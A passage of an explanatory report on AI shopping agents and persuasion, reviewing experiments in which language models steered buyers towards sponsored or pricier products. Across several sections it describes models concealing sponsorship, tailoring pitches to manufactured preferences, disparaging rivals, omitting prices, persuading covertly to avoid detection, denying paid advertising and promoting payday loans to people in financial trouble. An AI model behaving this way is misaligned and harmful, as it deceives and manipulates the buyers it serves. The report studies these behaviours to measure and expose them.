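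However, this is a correlation. People tell stories about things they have lived through, and their experience, rather than the story, may persuade others. Two earlier studies of the same forum, one by some of the same researchers, found a weaker link or none. Nabhani and colleagues attribute the difference to their own finer scoring.

### How to test it in a shop

None of these studies isolates the effect of an AI agent's storytelling on purchases. A retailer could do so by randomly assigning shoppers to versions of one agent that have the same name and manner and recommend the same shoe at the same price. The first version would list the features, the second would give the same facts in plain sentences, and the third would add a story while keeping the reply about as long as the second version's. Comparing the second and third would separate the effect of the story from the effect of using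 prose. A fourth version could choose a story to match what the shopper had just written, to test whether the match matters. The stories should come from real customers, because invented ones would deceive people who are spending their own money.

The retailer would count orders, and then returns over the next 60 days, because a story that increases both sales and returns has probably misled people about the shoes. If 3% of shoppers normally buy and a story raised that to 3.6%, the test would need about 14,000 shoppers per version for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A university laboratory would struggle to recruit that many, but a large retailer could do it easily.

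## Framing the choice: which options are shown, and how they are compared

Marta's story was about one pair of shoes, but most shoppers choose between several products. A selling agent can influence that choice without telling a story, through the products it shows, the features it compares and the words it uses to describe each product.

Psychologists often use "framing" more narrowly, to mean changes in wording alone. The standard theory of rational choice assumes that equivalent descriptions of a choice lead to the same preference. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) cites a lot of evidence that people don't behave this way. But an agent can both reword a choice and control what the buyer knows. If the man with the dog picks the better of the two vacuum cleaners Nell showed him, he has reasoned well, even if one of the other thirty-eight would have suited him better.

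### Asking what the buyer needs

One advantage of shopping through chat is that the agent can ask questions. If Nell learns that the man has stairs and a bad back, it can leave out the heavy machines. But answering takes effort, and in *How Much Should A Conversational Recommender System Converse?*, Kumar, Manshadi and Tumu weigh this effort against the better recommendations.

The answers also give a selling agent material for its pitch. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) set up a GPT-4 shopping assistant to discuss two Haruki Murakami novels, the realistic *Norwegian Wood* and the dreamlike *Kafka on the Shore*. They told it to favour one novel and not to lie. Three other AI models rated the conversations. In 83% of the conversations, at least two of these models judged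 that the assistant had asked about the reader's tastes in order to tailor its advice.

One reader liked fantasy and crime novels best. The assistant, which was favouring *Norwegian Wood*, conceded that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy. It then said that leaving one's usual genres is exciting and asked whether the reader agreed. The reader did, and in its next message the assistant recommended *Norwegian Wood* as a match for the reader's "adventurous spirit". The reader now had a second preference, which the assistant had suggested and which suited the book it was selling.

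An agent can create a need in the same way. In an invented example from Werner and colleagues, a traveller wants to spend a weekend nearby. The chatbot brings up the unpredictable weather, mentions more attractive places a short flight away and refers the traveller to an affiliated travel agent. The warning may be true, and some travellers would be glad of it. But if the buyer's answers could never lead the agent to recommend something cheaper, or nothing at all, its questions are there to sell.

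### Which options appear, and in what order

The agent then cuts the catalogue from forty vacuum cleaners to two or three, so the man has less to read. Each vacuum cleaner on the list also competes with only one or two others instead of thirty-nine.

Even chatbots with no sales aim seem to draw these short lists from a small pool. *What AI Recommends and Why*, from the advertising research organisation ARF, reports that chatbots asked for the "best" product tend to repeat a narrow set of familiar brands. In a follow-up experiment, small changes in the wording of a request changed which brands appeared, and less dominant brands did better when they matched particular product attributes. A shopper who asks for "a light vacuum cleaner for dog hair" may therefore see a different list from one who asks for "the best vacuum cleaner".

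Whether a product is shown may matter less than what the buyer learns about it. In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) used a field experiment to separate the effect of adding a product to those a person considers from the effect of informing them about how well it would suit them. The information had the stronger influence, particularly on less experienced consumers.

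Order alone also seems to do little in a chat. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. People chose the sponsored books only slightly more often than when a search page put them first. Order probably matters more when the agent tells people what it means, for example by calling the first product its "top pick". Such a label is useful if the first product is the closest match and the agent explains which criteria it used to rank the products.

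### Which features the agent compares

Two vacuum cleaners differ in dozens of ways, and a chat reply has room for three or four of them. The features Nell leaves out will hardly affect the man's decision unless he thinks of them himself. Leaving most of them out helps him, because he doesn't need trivial details, but it also lets Nell avoid mentioning the Corvane's weight.

A price difference is harder to judge than a benefit, so price needs particular care. Park, Han and Sela (2026), in *Splurging with Alexa*, give the example of a front-row seat for $174 and a back-row seat for $137. "Front row" sounds attractive at once, but the buyer has to work out that the front-row seat costs $37 more and then decide whether the view is worth that.

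One experiment tested the idea with a voice assistant, where a spoken price is gone as soon as the buyer has heard it. In it, 234 students imagined buying chocolates and chose between a standard box for $20.99 and a luxury box for $34.99. Of those who heard the offer from Alexa, 51.5% chose the luxury box, compared with 35% of those who read it on a web page. The listeners later answered fewer questions about the prices correctly (1.35 on average, against 2.47 for the readers), but did just as well on the flavours (1.51 in both groups).

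Another of their experiments compared a voice assistant with a text chatbot that used the same script. The 218 students chose between normal shipping for $2.75 and fast shipping for $11.75. Fast shipping was chosen by 51.9% of those who used the voice assistant, but only 23.8% of those who used the text chatbot and 23.2% of those who used a web page. A text conversation therefore doesn't by itself make people spend more, at least when the wording is neutral and the price stays on the screen. A typed pitch can still make one product's price easy to miss by adding four sentences about hazelnut and gold flakes. A buyer can counter this by asking for a table with the same features for every product.

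### Reference prices, gains and losses

People judge a price against another number, such as last month's price, the price of a more expensive model or their budget. If Nell writes that the Corvane "was $239 in October", the man may see the $189 price as a saving of $50. An accurate price history would help him decide whether to buy now or wait, but Nell can also cite only the one month when the price was high.

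Prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed, describes how such a reference point works. In this theory people value outcomes as gains or losses from the reference point, and not by how much money they end up with. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the following value function, where x is the amount gained or lost:

- For a gain, v(x) = x^0.88
- For a loss, v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

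The exponent of 0.88 means each additional euro counts slightly less than the one before. The loss weight of 2.25 means a loss counts more than twice as much as a gain of the same size, an effect called loss aversion.

A gain of €5 therefore has a value of 5^0.88, or about 4.1, and a loss of €5 has a value of −2.25 × 5^0.88, or about −9.3. An agent can describe the same €5 discount as a gain or as a loss. In "Order today and save €5", the reference point is the full price, so the discount is a gain with a value of 4.1. "Order today or you'll lose your €5 discount" makes the reduced price the reference point, so waiting means a loss with a value of −9.3. The buyer pays the same amount in both cases, but the theory predicts that the second wording is more persuasive.

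The exponent could also help explain why shops offer extras late in a conversation. If a buyer counts what she pays as a loss, spending €5 by itself has a value of −9.3, but adding €5 to a €60 bill lowers the total value by only 6.0. In a dialogue that Werner and colleagues invented, the agent first moves a shopper from a leather bag to a slightly more expensive fabric one, then asks whether she carries a laptop and offers a matching sleeve. A shopper who carries one might well want the sleeve, but the price of the bag makes the sleeve look cheaper than it would on its own.

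These numbers call for some caution because they come from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money and received a flat fee whatever they chose. In *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) collected 607 estimates of the loss weight from 150 papers and found a mean of 1.97 and a median of 1.69. They also describe two earlier, narrower reviews with lower averages. The table shows what each figure would mean for a €5 loss if the exponent stayed at 0.88.

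| Basis of the estimate | Loss weight | Value of losing €5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 graduate students, 1992 | 2.25 | −9.3 |
| Mean of 607 estimates | 1.97 | −8.1 |
| Earlier review of consumer brand choices | 1.49 | −6.1 |
| Earlier review of gambles | 1.31 | −5.4 |
| No loss aversion | 1.00 | −4.1 |

Researchers also disagree about whether loss aversion applies to small sums. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, reran an experiment that had found loss aversion, but removed features that set losses apart from gains, such as differences in size. In five studies with 2,001 people, they found no loss aversion for small amounts. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports loss aversion at both low and high stakes, but losses weighed only 1.25 to 1.45 times as much as gains, and the choices were hypothetical. Undark's *Among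 Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* quotes the behavioural scientists Eyal Ert and Ido Erev, who concluded that losses loom larger "in some settings, but not in others". Telling consumers they will lose a €5 discount may therefore work only a little better than telling them they will save €5, or no better.

Even an arbitrary number can act as a reference point. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the Behavioural Insights Team, describes an experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. In one question, participants said whether more or fewer babies are born in the US each day than a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then guessed the actual figure. Without AI, the median guess was about 24,000 higher after the large number than after the small one. Among people who received advice from an AI assistant, the gap was about 2,000.

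The true figure is about 9,900, and the assistant probably gave a number close to it. An assistant with no stake in the sale could likewise tell a shopper what a machine normally costs, whereas a shop's own agent can choose which number to give.

### Adding an inferior plan

A seller can also change a choice by adding an option that hardly anyone should want. BIT asked the same adults to imagine subscribing to a magazine. Half of them could choose between the first and third of these plans, and the other half saw all three:

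| Plan | Price for a year |
|---|---|
| Online only | $59 |
| Print only | $125 |
| Print and online | $125 |

With two plans, the buyer has to decide whether a paper magazine is worth another $66, which is hard to judge. The print-only plan adds a much easier comparison. It costs as much as the bundle and includes less, so the bundle is clearly better and its online access looks free. But this comparison doesn't help the buyer judge whether paper is worth $66. The print-only plan is a dominated option, and marketers call it a decoy when they add it to make another option look good.

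In this experiment, adding the decoy reduced the share of people who chose the online plan without AI advice from 78% to about 68%, but contrary to the textbook effect, the share who chose the bundle didn't rise. Roughly a tenth of people must therefore have picked the decoy itself, perhaps because they answered carelessly or wanted only the paper magazine. The seller would still have gained, since both print plans cost $125.

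Among people who received AI advice, the decoy reduced the online plan's share by about 30 percentage points and raised the average price people agreed to pay by about $20, compared with about $7 without AI. The assistant was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it was not instructed to sell anything. When BIT tested it, the assistant correctly identified the decoy and warned that it pushes people towards the bundle. The assistant then called the bundle the most logical choice on a direct comparison, which is the comparison the decoy is meant to create. Part of the larger drop in the online plan's share with AI advice arose because the assistant tended to push people towards the cheaper online plan when only two plans were offered.

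The result is less certain than the size of the sample suggests. Only 70% of the people who received the advice finished the survey, compared with 94% of those without AI, and BIT calculates that in the worst case this difference could shrink or even reverse the effect. The choices were also hypothetical. In a later question about gym memberships, which everyone answered without AI, the decoy worked about equally well in all the groups, so people had not learned from the earlier advice to resist it.

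A third plan can help the buyer. For example, a print-only plan for $80 would suit someone who never reads online. If the shop really does sell a dominated plan, an agent acting for the buyer would tell her to ignore it and decide whether she wants print at all.

### Describing the options unequally

The agent can also favour one product in how it describes them, without hiding the others. When Werner and colleagues told their assistant to favour *Kafka on the Shore*, it named that novel about 14.5 times per conversation and *Norwegian Wood* about 9 times. The counts reversed when they reversed the instruction.

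The assistant also described the same feature of a novel differently depending on which book it was selling. While selling *Norwegian Wood*, it warned a reader that *Kafka on the Shore* leaves mysteries unresolved, which might frustrate someone who likes neat conclusions. In another conversation it was selling *Kafka on the Shore*, and a reader said they would probably prefer *Norwegian Wood*. The assistant agreed that *Norwegian Wood* was moving, then added that many readers find the mixture of realism and surreal elements in *Kafka on the Shore* fascinating. Both remarks are fair, but a reader who hears only one will get a lopsided impression, and checking the facts won't correct it because neither remark is false.

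Buyers seem to take a short, flat description as a negative judgment of the product. Salvi and colleagues found that faint praise of the rivals predicted sales of sponsored products better than strong praise of the sponsored products did. But equal treatment isn't the right standard, because if one vacuum cleaner suits the man's flat much better, a good adviser should spend more words on it and mention the other's faults. The best check is to change the sponsor and see whether the descriptions change too, which Werner and colleagues' design makes possible.

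### Asking a question that presumes a purchase

The man can answer Nell's question about Thursday or Saturday delivery just by thinking about his week, but to decline he has to raise the subject himself and explain that he hasn't decided, which some people will find awkward. He may also picture the machine in his flat, so that backing out feels like giving something up, although how much this matters depends on the same disputed loss aversion.

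The question saves a step for a buyer who has already decided. Nell could keep that convenience and leave the decision open by asking "Would you like to order it, or compare a few more?" None of the experiments described here varied the closing question on its own, so its effect on purchases is unknown.

### A shopping experiment with real money

Most of these experiments used imaginary purchases, but in *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) had 265 people shop with real money. Each participant got €15 to spend on an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever was left. The researchers randomly assigned them to use ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a customised ChatGPT told to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

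People who used any of the three AI assistants spent more than those who searched on their own. The effect was largest for the customised ChatGPT, whose users spent over €1 more on average, about 7% of the budget. The products they bought had no better Amazon ratings. Each group had only about 66 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but spending was higher even with the two assistants that had no instruction to sell.

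The AI users also reported less trust than people who used ordinary search, and they found the task harder. This doesn't fit well with the idea that agents sell by winning people's confidence. Perhaps people who found the task tiring took the first acceptable suggestion.

Zac and Gal give two explanations for the extra spending. First, shoppers saw different products. Amazon's search tends to put best-selling products first, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which often charge more for the name. In large-scale simulations, a few of these brands dominated the top recommendations. Second, the assistants instructed to steer shoppers used slightly more positive and emotional language.

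The explanation is plausible, but the customised ChatGPT could recommend more expensive products as well as describe them more warmly. The experiment didn't vary these separately, so its extra effect may come from either. To separate them, two groups would have to see the same products with different descriptions.

Two conversations about a black T-shirt illustrate the wording. In one, the assistant asked whether the buyer wouldn't want "something that feels a little more premium", and offered a slightly more expensive shirt that "could make a difference in comfort and style". In the other, it said it had found several shirts under €15, then suggested that someone who would wear the shirt regularly might "invest just a bit more" in one that felt better made and lasted longer, because it "might save you in the long run".

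It would be hard to prove any of this false, because the assistant hedges with "could" and "might", and whether a shirt feels premium is a matter of taste. But the word "invest" presents extra spending as money that will come back, and the remark about regular wear moves the buyer's attention from today's price to the cost over a year or two. That is a sensible way to choose a T-shirt if the more expensive one lasts longer, but the assistant gave no reason to believe it does, such as the weight of the cotton or how the seams are sewn.

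The equal ratings don't settle whether buyers got anything for the extra money. A buyer who gives an €8 shirt five stars may mean that it was good for €8, so a cheap shirt and a better-made, more expensive one can get the same score. Many people probably also rate a shirt within days of getting it, before they know how well it washes. On the other hand, a famous label could lead buyers to rate an ordinary shirt more generously. The experiment shows that people paid more, but to find out whether it was worth it, the researchers would have to ask them a year later whether they still wear the shirt.

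## How far selling agents change purchases, and whether buyers notice

Zac and Gal measured how much shoppers spent. To test whether an agent can steer people towards a particular product, researchers have to pick the product, tell the agent to favour it and count how many people choose it.

### An early test with two novels

In January 2024, Werner and colleagues had 528 people in the UK chat with a GPT-4 assistant for ten minutes and then say which of two Murakami novels they would buy. The assistant favoured *Norwegian Wood* in one group and *Kafka on the Shore* in the other.

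About 36 more people in 100 chose a novel when the assistant favoured it than when the assistant favoured its rival. This difference is between two opposite sales pitches, so it overstates the effect of one pitch compared with neutral advice. The experiment had no neutral assistant, but if both pitches worked equally well, each changed the choices of about 18 people in 100.

Afterwards, 39% of participants did not realise that the assistant had been trying to influence them. Of those who did, 96.3% also named the right book, so most had clearly noticed something real. Noticing gave them little protection, as the assistant still shifted their choices. The effect was somewhat larger on people who hadn't noticed, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .09).

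The purchase was imaginary, and Werner and colleagues had picked two books with similar prices and ratings, so participants lost nothing by going along with the assistant.

### Five ways to offer an e-book

Salvi and colleagues ran a larger and more realistic experiment in January and February 2026. The participants were 2,012 people in the US who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles costing between $2.99 and $10, and expected to receive it free. (The researchers later found that they couldn't send the books and paid out the price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

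One in five of the books on display was sponsored. These were chosen at random, so on average they were as good and as suitable as the rest. A person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others chatted with one of five leading language models, which showed them five books per search, one of them sponsored. There were four versions of the chat:

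- **Placement:** the sponsored book came first, and every book kept its catalogue description.
- **Persuasion:** the model wrote the descriptions itself, with instructions to push people strongly towards sponsored books and never mention the sponsorship.
- **Persuasion with labels:** the model pushed just as hard, but participants received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
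- **Concealed persuasion:** the model had to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

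### How much the persuasion added

Persuasion increased the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points compared with the placement chat, which used the same models, catalogue and display of five books. Salvi and colleagues emphasise that persuasion nearly tripled the share compared with the search page, but that comparison also includes any effect of chatting instead of searching. The placement chat is therefore a better baseline for the effect of persuasion. Switching from the search page to the placement chat added only 4.4 points, which could be chance.

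The two chats still differed in who wrote the descriptions. Honest descriptions of all five books in the model's own words might also have influenced people, but there is no reason they would have favoured a randomly chosen book. The slant therefore probably accounts for nearly all of the 34 points.

Of 100 shoppers, about 27 would have picked a sponsored book without persuasion. Assuming persuasion deterred none of them, it led about 34 of the other 73, or nearly half, to pick one.

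The rate ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 people per model, the differences between models were not statistically significant, but every model sold far more sponsored books than expected by chance. The instructions for unlabelled persuasion included a statement that participants had agreed to be deceived, which a shop could not truthfully claim. This statement may have made the models more willing to comply, but they used almost the same tactics in the labelled version, where the instructions did not include it.

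### Persuasion with a warning and labels

Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels (55.5%, compared with 61.2% without them). The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not establish whether labels work. After adjustment for the researchers' ten comparisons, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. Salvi and colleagues chose a sample size to detect effects of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a real fall of 5 or 6 points, which would still matter to a retailer with millions of customers.

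The evidence that persuasion still works despite labelling is much stronger. Even with the warning and labels, people chose sponsored books 28.6 percentage points more often than in the placement chat, with an adjusted range starting at 19.5.

The comparison between labelled and unlabelled persuasion also has two weaknesses. The unlabelled group took part in late January and the labelled group about two weeks later, in a second study, so the people in the two groups may have differed slightly. Participants got the warning and the labels together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

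Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book, not as a reason to discount the chatbot's advice. The label's position may have contributed, because it appeared only beside the sponsored book, while the models did some of their selling by describing the other four unflatteringly. In some conversations the models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### The cost of concealment

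Telling the model to hide its intent weakened the persuasion. Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, still 13.8 points above the placement chat. A company that concealed its persuasion this way would thus keep about 40% of the increase in sponsored choices over the placement chat.

In return, it would attract very little suspicion. Only 14.6% of people reported any bias, not significantly more than the 10.7% in the placement chat. The model had instructions to keep all the descriptions at a similar length, which weakened one of the easiest clues to spot. Descriptions of sponsored books were still 29 words longer on average than the others, compared with a gap of 67 words in the persuasion chat.

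### What counts as noticing

Salvi and colleagues measured detection accuracy with two questions. They first asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then marked the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Those who said no scored zero. In the persuasion chat, only 22.3% reported a bias, but they usually identified sponsored books correctly, scoring 80.1% on average. The average for the whole group was therefore 17.9%.

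People can also answer "yes" out of general suspicion. In the placement chat, those who reported a bias scored only 37.6%. In the concealed version, those who reported one scored 68.0%, so some of them had probably spotted the persuasion.

About 60% of the people given the labelled version reported no bias, even though they received a warning and were shown labels. They may have noticed the labels but not thought of an openly sponsored book as "bias". The survey did not ask whether they had seen the labels.

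The way researchers ask also helps to explain why 61% of people noticed the steering in the Murakami experiment. Werner and colleagues told participants beforehand that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Afterwards they asked directly whether it had tried to influence the choice, and offered a £2 bonus for correct answers. Participants had also spent ten minutes hearing about just two books. Real shoppers seldom get that much help, so the lower figures are probably closer to how often they notice steering.

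### Advertising inside ordinary answers

People may also see a product without recognising that it is being advertised. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied this in a general chatbot in *GenAI Advertising*, later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*. They told 179 people in the US that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants used the chatbot for about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals, writing a story or drafting a cover letter.

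The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. About a third of participants got ordinary answers, a third got answers with advertising in the text, and a third got answers with both advertising in the text and a "Sponsored" link at the bottom right. The system identified the topic of the conversation, built a profile of the user from what they typed and picked one of ten products linked to the topic. It then prompted the model to work the product into its answer. Products came up nearly eight times per conversation on average.

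Between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertising links for sources. Counting the people who noticed brands would therefore greatly overstate how many knew they were looking at advertising.

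The link did not help much. 29 people, about half of those who had it, never noticed it, and at most four clicked on it. Roughly 18 asked the chatbot itself about the advertising. One of them reported asking whether it was being paid to advertise and being told no.

People rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and more helpful when they contained unlabelled advertising, but this is weak evidence because each group had about 30 people. Once the researchers raised the subject of advertising, many participants called it intrusive or manipulative. One objected that the chatbot had written a cover letter describing how the applicant used the design tool Canva to make classroom materials.

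Tang and colleagues did not measure purchases, and only seven participants clicked on any link in the chatbot's answers. The chatbot also advertised at every relevant opportunity, which probably made the ads easier to notice than occasional ones would be.

### Which tactics went with success

To find out how the models had sold the e-books, Salvi and colleagues looked for eleven tactics in the models' descriptions, six that promote a book and five that disparage it. Three AI models checked every description, and a tactic counted only if all three found it. On a sample of 75 descriptions, the results largely agreed with those of two human researchers.

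For each of the most common tactics, the table shows the difference between how often the models used it on sponsored books and on their rivals. A difference of 96 points means the models used the tactic on almost every sponsored book and almost no rival.

| Tactic | Used more on | Persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise beyond the catalogue description | Sponsored books | 96 points | – |
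| Linking the book to the reader's tastes | Sponsored books | 65 points | 33 points |
| Flattering claims that the catalogue can't confirm | Sponsored books | 43 points | – |
| Caveats and warnings | Rivals | 55 points | 38 points |
| Flat, minimal descriptions | Rivals | 42 points | 8 points |

(A dash marks figures left out here.)

The researchers give "A collection of cosmic horror short stories" as one example of a flat description, which is accurate but gives no reason to read the book. Provably false praise was rare, with a difference of only 3 points.

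Of the model's tactics, adding caveats about rival books was most strongly linked to people choosing the sponsored one. With the other tactics held constant, people were 20.9 points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the model attached caveats to every rival and none to the sponsored book than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 18.9 points for describing rivals flatly and 11.8 points for linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes.

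Praise had no significant link to success, but this doesn't show that praise is useless, because the models praised nearly every sponsored book and there were hardly any conversations without praise for comparison.

These are only associations, because the models chose their own tactics. Suppose a reader asks for a novel about the Second World War and only the sponsored book is set during the war. Even an honest assistant would add caveats to the other four, and the reader would probably choose the sponsored book with or without them. When the researchers controlled for features of writing style such as length, the links to single tactics also weakened, and none remained statistically significant. To test whether caveats change choices, they would have to forbid the model to use caveats in a random half of conversations.

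### Did people want the books they chose?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, told them which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

| Version | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, placement | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
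| Chat, persuasion with labels | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The first decisions did not differ significantly between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people who had merely given in to the chatbot should have readily taken the dollar. That is plausible, but about two thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so many evidently didn't care much which book they had picked. The five books on display were also the closest matches to the person's request, so anyone the chatbot steered from one to another may have lost very little.

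The explanation reduced the share of people who kept their book by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions. Most people had already taken the dollar, so the drop was larger as a share of those who had kept their book. In the unlabelled persuasion chat, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book, about one in six, gave it up after the explanation. Five people switched from the dollar to the book.

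Some of them may have realised that the chatbot had oversold the book, while others may have just resented the manipulation. The share also fell by 3.2 points in the placement chat, where the model had not slanted anything, which suggests that part of the fall was a reaction to the explanation itself. It fell by 5.0 points in the labelled version, so the explanation still affected people who had been warned at the start.

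People rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5 in both the placement chat and the persuasion chat, so no one could have detected the persuasion from customer satisfaction scores.

### From e-books to real shops

E-books are cheap, and participants didn't pay for theirs. The researchers also asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone buying a sofa would have more reason to read reviews and compare prices, so the results may not carry over to purchases like that, or to financial products. Each person used the chatbot only once. Over several months, shoppers might come to trust an agent more, or learn to give its advice less weight.

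Choosing the sponsored books at random made the experiment easy to interpret but less like real advertising. A publisher of war novels would pay to appear when somebody asks for a war novel. Its book would fit the request better than a random one, so the agent might persuade more people to buy it, but those buyers would also be more likely to enjoy it.

Everyone in the experiment had to choose a book, so it couldn't show whether an agent gets people to buy when they would otherwise have bought nothing. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested this on 100 live websites, including shops, hotels and service companies. It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to different versions of the sites between May and September 2026. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with a sales agent called Javo than with no agent (margin of error 5.1% to 14.9%). This figure includes visitors who never opened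 the chat and deducts refunds and cancellations. Javo introduced itself as an AI.

The company that sells Javo ran this trial, so it had an interest in the result, although random assignment and the deduction of refunds were sound choices. The 10% also combines the effects of help and persuasion. For example, an agent that tells a customer whether a sofa will fit through the door may win a sale without any pressure.

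A second comparison in the trial comes closer to measuring skill at selling. Some visitors got an agent with the same tools and instructions as Javo, but running on a general-purpose model. Javo's model was trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, and part of its training favoured replies that had moved a customer closer to buying or booking. Tannenbaum found that, among visitors who chatted, the rate of purchases, bookings and enquiries was 21.6% higher with Javo than with the other agent.

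*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an earlier trial in which a retail platform tested a chatbot in September and October 2023 on 44,000 customers who had asked for help before buying. According to Tannenbaum, the chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service. Some of these customers may have bought simply because they got an answer to their question.

Neither trial measured whether the agent steered buyers towards a sponsor's products. A shop's agent could move a third of its customers from one brand to another without changing total sales, and an experiment that measured only revenue would not detect the shift.

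## Persuading buyers into a worse choice

People whom the chatbot steered to a sponsored e-book may have lost very little. But a company whose vacuum cleaner loses most fair comparisons may have more reason to pay for promotion than one whose vacuum cleaner sells well without it. The harm to buyers then depends on whether a language model will promote the worse product when a company wants it to, and whether people will follow its recommendation.

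### Deciding which product is worse

Suppose the man with the dog buys the $189 Corvane and tells the shop he is happy with it. That is poor evidence that he chose well, because he has never used the $129 Pellow and Nell taught him what to look for. But nobody else can call the Corvane a mistake just because it costs $60 more, since he may have thick carpets and think the suction is worth it.

Researchers therefore need a standard for measuring harm that doesn't depend on what the buyer chooses or what the agent told him. The cleanest approach is to offer a choice in which taste hardly matters, such as the same item at two prices. A dominated option also works, because it leaves the buyer worse off than an available alternative would, whatever happens. In most shopping, however, every product has real advantages and drawbacks. Researchers then have to write down the buyer's needs and budget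 beforehand and judge each product against them, and reasonable people may disagree with their judgments.

### Whether models will push the worse product

In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave when a company's income conflicts with a customer's interest. In their main test, 23 models each acted as a booking assistant that could recommend either of two flights, one of which was sponsored and nearly twice as expensive. The instructions nudged the models towards the sponsor without ordering them to sell.

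Most of the models recommended the expensive flight, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning made no significant difference.

The researchers then varied the traveller's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted an equation to each model's recommendations:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

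Log-odds are a way of writing a probability so that separate influences can be added. Here α is the model's tendency to favour the sponsored flight before money is considered, β is the weight of the traveller's extra cost, and γ is the weight of the company's commission. Dividing by wealth makes an extra $400 count a hundred times as much for a traveller with $1,000 as for one with $100,000.

Most models responded more consistently to the traveller's wealth than to the commission, but almost all of them started with a moderate or strong leaning towards the sponsored flight. On average, the models still recommended the expensive ticket in 21% of cases when the traveller had enough money only for the cheaper one, and in 32% when the traveller couldn't afford either.

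In another test, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the assistant to book it. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, it brought up the more expensive sponsored flight about 94% of the time. Mentioning an alternative can help the customer, so the wording matters too. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in about 95% of the replies that mentioned it. Wu and colleagues had shuffled which airlines were sponsors, so an unbiased assistant should have favoured the sponsored flight at most half the time.

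They found no false statements about either flight, but on average 21% of the models' replies that mentioned the sponsored flight omitted its price, and 65% omitted the fact that it was sponsored. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably, yet it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

The most worrying test involved payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the assistant's instructions were to promote a lender when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models suggested the lender in more than 60% of their answers, and some did so every time. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested it in at most 1% of its answers.

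In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel blog View from the Wing objects that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions. It adds that Wu and colleagues treated the lowest price as best for the user, although some travellers would happily pay more for a better airline. Both points have some merit. The experiment isn't evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steer their own users towards sponsors.

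But when a shop or a travel site writes the instructions, the buyer has to worry about a model that follows them. The objection also doesn't fit the loan test well. The instructions in that test allowed the assistant to promote the lender only for the user's benefit, and nine models promoted it anyway.

A well-meaning company also can't count on its assistant to follow instructions. When Wu and colleagues told the booking assistants to consider only the customer's interest, many improved but still recommended the expensive flight some of the time. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often got worse, recommending it more than 90% of the time. A company that wants an honest assistant would therefore have to test what it recommends.

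*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated parts of this work on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53.0%. The OpenAI models also promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, recommendations of the expensive flight fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and 0% for the OpenAI models. The models could evidently compare fares, but the sponsor's advantage depended on users not asking for a comparison.

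### Two funds, one of them always worse

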